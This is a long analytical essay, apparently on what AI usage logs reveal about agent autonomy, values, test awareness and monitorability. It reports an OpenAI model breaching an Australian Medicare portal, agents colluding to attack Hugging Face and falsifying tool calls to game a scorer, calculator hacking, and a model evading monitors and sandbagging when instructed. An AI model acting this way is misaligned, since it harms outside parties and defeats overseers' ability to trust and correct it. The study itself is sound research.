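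The Claude Code study may exaggerate the advantage of experts, because Claude rated each user's expertise from the same transcript in which it judged success. A session that goes well may make the user's instructions look more precise than they were. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, but these controls can't remove an error that affects both ratings.

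### What successes and missing tasks establish

METR considers a single impressive success in a transcript evidence of capability, but it shows only what the model could do with the help it received. That help can be substantial, since users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical Claude Code session. Evidence that the model can do the same task alone has to come from a case in which it did so, and judging how reliably it can do so also requires counting the failed attempts.

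In the earlier example, the log contained 25 successes and 15 failures from a population of 100 ten-hour tasks. If the successes are genuine, the model can do at least 25% of the tasks. It might also be able to do some or all of the 60 tasks that nobody brought to it, so the share could be as high as 85%. That upper limit assumes that the 15 failures were the model's fault. If poor instructions caused them, the limit is 100%. A real log also wouldn't show that there were 100 tasks.

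Tasks can be missing from the data for many reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Employers may forbid the use of AI for them, the model may lack access to the necessary files, or nobody may have thought to ask. Anthropic's privacy rules also remove tasks with fewer than 15 conversations, or 0.0015% of a sample of one million. When projecting productivity growth, Anthropic assumed that AI brings no improvement on tasks missing from its data. This is a cautious assumption for estimating current benefits, but a task's absence from the data doesn't show that Claude can't do it.

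Researchers can narrow the range by testing the tasks that users don't bring. In the example, the model can do only 5 of the 60 missing tasks. If researchers tested 20 of them at random, the model would probably succeed on one or two. That would be enough to show that its true success rate on ten-hour tasks is much closer to 25% than to 85%.

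## What agent logs say about autonomy and risky actions

Users decide which tasks an agent gets and how much freedom it has. Agent logs hold more evidence about these choices than chat logs do, because they record each tool call, how long the agent ran before it stopped, whether the user had to approve its actions, and when the user interrupted. Anthropic used such records in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy and concluded that people give models less autonomy than the models could handle.

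The study combined data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it owns the product, but people use it overwhelmingly for programming. The public API covers many kinds of agents from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably join their requests into sessions. For example, a travel firm's agent might read a customer's email, look up flights, book one and charge a card. An analyst who samples the booking from the API data can read the conversation up to that point, but can't see whether someone at the firm checked the booking first or whether the agent cancelled it a minute later.

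### How long Claude Code works alone

The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

Anthropic suggests that the fall came partly from new users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly from people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. New users alone could lower the figure substantially, even if nobody changed their habits. If they sent as many turns as existing users but never let Claude run for long, the 99.9th percentile for all turns would fall to the 99.8th percentile for existing users' turns. Claude Code was also growing quickly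 in the autumn, so new users may have held the figure down then too. In that case, the early users' longest turns grew by more than the chart shows.

Run time also depends on factors unrelated to autonomy. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast, which would cut an hour of continuous writing to 24 minutes. Slow software lengthens runs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from Jellyfish's customers, examined a small sample of the longest runs. One agent had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another was making a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing anything. Jellyfish puts the 99.9th percentile of run time at 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's figure, but its measure includes idle gaps and its data cover different companies and later months.

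### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang". It infers this gap partly from the smooth growth of the longest turns, since turn length should jump with each new model if it depended only on capability. But its chart shows a seven-day average across all users, and people may take weeks to switch models, so a jump could easily look like gradual growth. Jellyfish plotted two models separately and did find a change at a release. The longest turns held at around 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, rose above 150 during the early adoption of Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90. That spike may reflect who switched first, since people with long jobs have the most reason to try a new model.

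Anthropic's data on its own staff are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater independence evidently didn't prevent better results. But Anthropic released a new model during those months, and people interrupt less when the work is going well, so the better results may have caused the fall in interventions. The figures can't show how the same model would have done with fewer interventions.

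Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but that figure is for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. If the risk of failure is constant for each hour a person would need to do the task, a model that completes half of all five-hour tasks reaches 90% success only on tasks of up to about 46 minutes, and 99% on tasks of up to about four minutes. Users therefore have good reason to check in often when a mistake would do serious damage.

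OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* makes a similar inference about ChatGPT, using the model's effort on each reply to measure how deeply people use it. But effort can be low because the question is easy, such as how long to cook salmon, and not because the person is leaving useful capability unused.

The usage data make an overhang plausible, at least for some tasks, but an experiment would test it far better. A company could randomly assign similar tasks to sessions with frequent or rare check-ins, then ask reviewers who don't know how often each session had check-ins to judge the finished work.

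### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newer users check every step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

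That explanation is sensible, but the study compares different people. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it appeared on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took about five a day. People who use Claude Code that heavily may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. To find out whether experience leads people to use auto-approval more, Anthropic would have to compare the same users' early and later sessions.

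Not every interruption is a form of oversight. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% were users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone. The averages also don't show who is interrupting. Experienced users who still approve each step could account for most of the increase, while those on auto-approval may hardly watch at all. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions separately.

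Jellyfish's supervision figures show low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns and 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this gap follows from the definition of "low", which is that the person was active for at most 30% of the turn. One minute of typing counts as low involvement in a 94-minute turn, where it is about 1% of the time, but not in a two-minute turn, where it is half.

Claude also stops on its own to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. These questions shorten turns, so a model that becomes more careful and asks more often will appear less autonomous when autonomy is measured by run time. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary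 questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Failures to stop are harder to count because logs contain no entry for a question that Claude should have asked but didn't.

### Risk ratings for a million tool calls

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human involved in some way. It rated only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It also classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

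In Anthropic's manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when the text contained a user's message that the agent was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Actual involvement could still be higher, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in another system that the API data doesn't cover.

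The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it is a poor measure of how many sessions include an irreversible step. If every session consisted of 124 file edits and one email to a customer, 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every session would include an irreversible step. The figure would also be 0.8% if one session in 125 did nothing but send emails and the rest did nothing irreversible. The first case would require a check in every session, and the second would require close attention to a few customers, but Anthropic can't tell which is happening without grouping calls by session. Counting by tool call probably also exaggerates the contrast in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which relies on software engineering making up nearly half of tool calls.

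The group of actions with the highest average risk, at 6.0, involved hiding code that steals access keys inside legitimate-looking features. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups are security evaluations, which can look the same as real activity in its records. An analyst who treats all such calls as real therefore exaggerates the danger, but may miss an actual theft by dismissing them as tests. Customers could label their test traffic, but a thief could use the same label.

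The scores are useful only for comparison, and Anthropic advises against reading any single score in absolute terms. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading, for example, averaged 2.2 for risk, less than the 3.6 for responding to fire emergencies and providing fire safety information. Anthropic also excluded groups with too few customers or calls, so an unusual and dangerous use by one customer would not appear.

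### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions measured autonomy by who made the decisions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning (what to do) or execution (how to do it), and attributed it to the user or to itself. Users made 70% of the planning decisions but only about 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16 actions per prompt.

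Users whom Claude rated as experts also got more work from each prompt. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of the gap in actions reflects other differences between their sessions. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up its five-point scale of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before adjustment.

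More actions per prompt don't necessarily mean the user delegated more judgment. An accountant who specifies twelve checks for a spreadsheet may trigger twelve actions while making all the important decisions herself. Precise instructions are also one of the signs Claude uses to rate expertise, so a more detailed prompt could raise both the rating and the number of actions.

The Claude Code data in both of Anthropic's studies cover only interactive sessions. Software can also start Claude Code with nobody present, and Anthropic says that this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. The detailed evidence on autonomy therefore leaves out the use that probably has the least supervision. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of interactive sessions spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%, while the share spent fixing code fell from 33% to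 19%. A mistake in software that customers are already using can do damage before anyone reviews it, so this shift could raise risk even if users gave Claude no more freedom than before.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages, and uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It at least collaborated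 on more than 90%. Raj notes in *AI is now building AI* that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area measured.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Also, if much of the work in February was only slightly below the cut-off for AL4, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it above the cut-off in six months. Anthropic could test both problems by having people rate a random sample of records from each month without knowing the date.

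Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 25% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its safety tests, reports no sustained doubling of research speed. Both can be true if Claude leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose researchers used to do 100 tasks a month, and Claude now leads 35 extra ones. Claude then leads about 26% of the 135 tasks, but the original 100 take as long as before.

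Research may still speed up considerably without doubling in speed. If Claude had instead taken over 26 of every 100 hours of existing work and finished them instantly, the same work would take 74 hours, making research about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would also require large time savings on the work where Claude only collaborates, which the index doesn't measure.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking the effects of automation as well as its extent, including whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research and whether human oversight can keep pace. They also suggest measuring capital's share of research spending, which would help show whether companies are replacing researchers' labour with computing. Outsiders can't yet compile such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown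 University, describes the evidence as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### The Medicare breach and the delay in noticing it

A provider can record a serious event without anyone noticing it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that this happened during internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes the model as experimental, internal-only and without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

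TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun reviewing old runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It then took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the access, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

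Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, from documents released to parliament, that OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one minute per run, a person would need about 1,900 years to read a billion without a break. Companies therefore depend on automated monitors to select what people see. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitor for completed agent work flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that people see about one in every one to two million. A separate monitor checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 decisions in August. This low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most problems.

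Even after reviewers find the right run, it may not be clear what happened in it. OpenAI told Services Australia by email on 10 September that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its 28 September statement, as reported by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review also found activity involving three other Australian agencies. A log of the model's actions can't show how much of an agency's information should have been accessible. OpenAI said this was unclear for one of the three, because it depended on the agency's own access policies.

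OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. At the same parliamentary hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites. How reassuring this is depends on how reliably its search could detect such breaches. OpenAI is still looking for other cases, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that its review now goes back to November 2025.

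## What real conversations say about a model's dispositions and reasoning

Searching for breaches can show that an agent did something forbidden, but it shows little about how the model behaves otherwise. Most of that evidence is in ordinary conversations where nothing went wrong. In 2025 Anthropic analysed several hundred thousand of these to find out which values Claude expresses.

### The values Claude expresses

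*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from 18 to 25 February 2025, about 90% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model removed conversations in which Claude's replies relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that Claude's replies demonstrated in each remaining conversation.

In this study, a value is any consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to guide a reply, whether or not Claude names it. If a user complains that her job doesn't match her role and Claude suggests that she reshape the role herself, the label might be "personal agency". For users, the model listed only values they stated outright, a stricter rule meant to protect their privacy.

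The model identified 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%, but three quarters of Claude's values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. The common values appeared across many kinds of tasks, while many of the rarer ones depended on the request. For example, "healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice and "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics.

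The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. It often expressed authenticity when users valued it, but when they valued deception, it tended to express honesty and "ethical integrity". Claude strongly supported users' values in 28.2% of conversations, mildly supported them in 14.5%, and resisted them in 5.4%. The strongest resistance mostly came when users wanted harmful or explicit content.

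Like any overall rate, that 5.4% depends on what people ask for as well as on Claude's disposition. It also depends on which conversations are counted. One classifier detected user values to respond to in 64.3% of conversations, which would mean Claude resisted in about 8% of those. The stricter classifier detected stated values in only 45.1%, which could put the rate as high as 12%.

Huang and colleagues rank the links between values and tasks by the adjusted residual, a statistic that shows how far a count departs from what chance would produce. They treat a larger residual as a stronger association, but residuals also grow with the number of conversations. Residuals are therefore good evidence that a link exists but a poor measure of its strength. Suppose a value appears in 2% of all conversations and 4% of those about one task. With 1,000 conversations about the task, the residual is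 about 4.5, and with 4,000 it is about 9, although the value is twice as common as usual in both cases.

### Where an expressed value comes from

Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. The labels therefore describe the text well, but they don't explain why the assistant wrote it that way. For example, if the assistant drafts a courteous email to a tenant's landlord, the labelling model may write "professionalism" without establishing why the assistant was courteous.

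A value Claude expresses may come from the user's request, since an email to a landlord calls for a professional tone whoever writes it. Among conversations where the user displayed a value, Huang and colleagues found that Claude expressed the same value in 20.1% of those where it supported the user and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. They leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. Some of the mirroring may have little to do with ethics. Users most often expressed "authenticity" when creating marketing content, writing fiction or working on job applications and career plans, so the word may often mean that an advertisement should sound natural.

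Professionalism could also come from training or from the system prompt, the instructions that a provider or business places before the conversation. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the observed values fit those aims. Successful training would produce that match, but users who mostly want competent help would also make those values more common.

Finally, the label may depend on which model assigns it. A Claude model labelled Claude's conversations, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness. They also suggest that it may recognise the principles behind another Claude model's replies better than an outsider would.

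To separate these explanations, researchers need to change one thing at a time. They could have the model answer the same conversation openings with and without the system prompt, with the user's stated aim altered, and before and after a stage of training. People and a labelling model from another company would then label the replies without knowing which condition produced them. Suppose professionalism appears in 60% of the original replies, in 55% without the system prompt, and in 20% when the tenant asks for an email that sounds furious. The tenant's request would then explain far more of the professionalism than the system prompt does.

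Comparing models in ordinary traffic can't isolate their dispositions, because their users and tasks also differ. In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, so neither kind of change cleanly measures a model's own dispositions.

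### Behaviour that tests miss

Real traffic can show dispositions that tests miss, partly because it is so varied. Huang and colleagues found "dominance" and "amorality" among Claude's rarest values, which pointed to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Most of these unwanted values appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 in the whole sample. Real traffic also contained what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

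The other reason is that models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways, using transcripts from GPT-5.2. They prompted the same model separately to classify each transcript as a test or not. They also used monitors to search the chain of thought for statements that the model was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how the oversight process works.

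| Source of the transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

Scheming means covertly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The column for reasoning that mentions being tested covers alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers want. The zeros for capability tests are therefore unsurprising.

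The detector's results show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, which may differ from what it considers while working. It seemed to rely largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

Tests could be very misleading if a model can tell them from real conversations. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it distinguished them as well as the detector does, it would misbehave in about 0.95% of real conversations and at most about 0.01% of tests. The table doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way, but Williams and colleagues found that reasoning about tests or oversight seemed to influence the model's decisions more often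 in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

The replayed conversations, in which a model answers recorded openings afresh, came much closer to real use than the tests did, but still differed somewhat. About 54 of 299,000 real transcripts contained reasoning about being tested, compared with about 21 of 300,000 replayed ones, a difference too large to be due to chance. The comparison between real use and the tests also doesn't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of subject matter. The real traffic came from ChatGPT and excluded OpenAI's coding agent, while several of the tests involved coding. Real coding sessions might prompt more reasoning about how someone will check the work.

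### Three records of a model's reasoning

The figures for mentions of being tested cover only what the model wrote. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and whether anyone can find out depends on which of three kinds of record is available. *Outputs* are the replies and tool calls. The *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which providers usually hide from users but can store. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token.

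Outputs alone often can't show how a model reached them. The tenant's assistant told her that the landlord couldn't keep £400 for repainting. It could have produced the same sentence by applying a legal rule from its search results, by repeating the conclusion that web pages about deposits usually reach, or by siding with the person asking.

Changing the question can help distinguish these explanations. If the landlord described the same facts and the assistant told him he could keep the money, the most likely explanation would be that it was siding with the user. If the answer stayed the same, a researcher could change the age of the paint from three years to three weeks. An assistant that applied the rule should then reconsider, while one that repeated the usual conclusion might not. A usage log contains only the version the tenant wrote. Other tenants and landlords ask about deposits,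 but the facts of their cases differ, so comparing the answers they receive is much less informative than a controlled experiment.

### How much the written reasoning reveals

A chain of thought might directly show how the assistant reached its answer, for instance if it wrote "She is upset, so I'll agree with her." But the model also generates this text, and it could reach its answer one way and describe another. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reports the process that actually produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if it helps a reader detect or predict the behaviour of interest. A chain of thought that leaves out most of the model's reasoning can still be monitorable if, for example, it mentions a plan to cheat.

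Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's evidence was fairly encouraging. In a study with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, OpenAI found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. It also reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. Neither result shows that the reasoning was complete. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described the chain of thought as valuable for monitoring but "fragile". Williams and colleagues mention that monitoring could fail if models reasoned less legibly, skipped important steps, or learned to obscure their intentions.

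The benefit of reading a model's reasoning also varies by task. Williams and colleagues used public WildChat conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave in real use. For misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the chain of thought and 3.1 when they couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

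OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. According to the system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell at most output lengths.

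OpenAI told Astra to hide its behaviour, so these results mainly show that it can. They don't establish how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Lower monitorability makes OpenAI's favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose both models misbehaved in 100 tasks, but the monitor caught 80 of Sol's and only 40 of Astra's. The flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. How much this matters depends on how heavily the monitor relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI also found that Astra took fewer potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests.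 Results like these are stronger evidence of better behaviour when graders can verify them from the model's actions, such as whether it deleted data.

Future designs could put less of the reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique, which could make models' reasoning steps completely opaque to people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

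### What activations add

A model's activations can contain signs of reasoning that it never writes down, but researchers need a way to interpret them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations into a short list of words that they make the model more likely to say, now or later.

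The method first measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer. It averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives a matrix for each layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read a new activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the step that the model normally uses to choose its next token. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring ones form the list. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out ideas that the model is generally ready to put into words, instead of effects peculiar to one passage.

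In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the words indicated that the model had noticed a bug in code or a prompt injection (an instruction planted to manipulate it) in search results.

The lens also helps detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. In some alignment tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional" even though the model hadn't written that it suspected a test. When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it hadn't shown before. This is better evidence than the words alone because it suggests that recognising the test had helped suppress the behaviour. Removing part of a model's activations can also disrupt other things,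 so the relevant comparison is with removing unrelated representations of similar strength.

A list of words is still ambiguous. If "fake" appeared while the assistant read the tenant's messages, the model might suspect that it was being tested or that the landlord had faked an invoice. A missing word is weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the basic lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model. Most of the model's internal features also lie outside the part the lens can read. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the representations the lens finds, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning.

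Providers can apply such methods to real traffic without storing all the activations, which would take an enormous amount of space. In a hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer, each token would need 2 megabytes, and a 1,000-token conversation would need 2 gigabytes. A provider that has kept the full text, including the hidden reasoning, can instead run it through the same version of the model again and recompute the activations almost exactly. Outsiders usually can't, because they have neither the hidden reasoning nor the model's files.

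The published work on real data has simpler aims and mostly uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial conversations to recognise when a conversation could lead to significant harm. On real-world data, the probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using around a millionth of the computation. They need so little because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed.

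Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained several kinds of probe on artificial examples and tested whether they could find personal information in real production data. These probes read the activations of a small separate model that processes the text alongside the main system, so they can detect an address in a message but can't show how the assistant interpreted it. McKenzie and colleagues' probes read the monitored model's own activations, but they are used to recognise risky conversations, which is much easier than explaining why the model replied as it did.

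### Motives in the Hugging Face logs

In August 2026 METR tried to determine from logs why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, during ExploitGym, a test of agents' ability to break into software through a specified flaw. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 agent transcripts with full chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, and to be less interested in stealing the answers.

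The agents' situation supports this conclusion. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours of starting to share information, they worked out how to generate the correct answers anyway. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use, whereas knowing how the scorer worked might have let them get credit for the answers they already had. This argument is based on what the agents knew and did before the attack, so it doesn't require taking a single stated motive at face value.

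METR also had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reasons for joining, with more than one allowed. The models labeled 97 agents as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. At least 86 agents therefore received both labels, so these counts hardly distinguish the two motives. When the models chose one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

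That result favours METR's conclusion, but not by a wide margin. If the models had wrongly assigned 15 of the 60 agents to the scorer group and those agents wanted solutions, the groups would be equal in size. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want other agents' transcripts to learn how the scorer had treated them. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful to share.

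The labelling models' reliability was also questionable. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the labelling model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no evidence that the models lied in their analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

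Small changes in definition also had large effects. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, found around 50%.

Agents falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. The agents did not seem to try to falsify their chains of thought, even though a scorer reading the whole transcript would have seen those too. One agent raised the question of whether its thoughts were logged. This makes the written reasoning more credible than the record of actions in this case, although the reasoning may still have been incomplete.

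The logs show what the agents knew more clearly than what they wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One continued partly because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. The search may have missed others, since a similar search for falsified tool calls missed several cases, including one by the agent that set up the main message board.

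The agents' apparent willingness to attack also depends heavily on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, which is at most 3.5% assuming there were at least 20,000. But most agents never encountered the message board where the attack was organised. Among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The second figure is closer to measuring a disposition, because it describes what agents did once they were in the relevant situation. However, these agents were reading and answering one another's messages, so their decisions weren't independent.

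One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have joined because they treated other agents' requests as instructions, and any interest they stated in the scorer could have come afterwards. To help separate these explanations, researchers could place new agents in an isolated copy of the situation and truthfully tell half of them that the scorer checks only the answer. Those agents should submit their answers and not join the attack if interest in the scorer was the main motive, but many should join anyway if they mainly followed their peers. METR couldn't run this test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

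## Replaying old conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

The test that METR couldn't run would have put agents back into the same situation with one fact changed. A company can run a related experiment on ordinary chats before it releases a model. It takes conversations that people had with the old model and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI published this method in June 2026 under the name *deployment simulation*. Both models answer the same requests, so differences between their replies can't come from differences in their users, as they can in live traffic.

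### The five steps

Williams and colleagues set out the method like this:

1. OpenAI samples user messages at random from the old model's recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest. If the sample included the tenant's request for an email, the opening would contain her question about the deposit, the old model's answer and the request.
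2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
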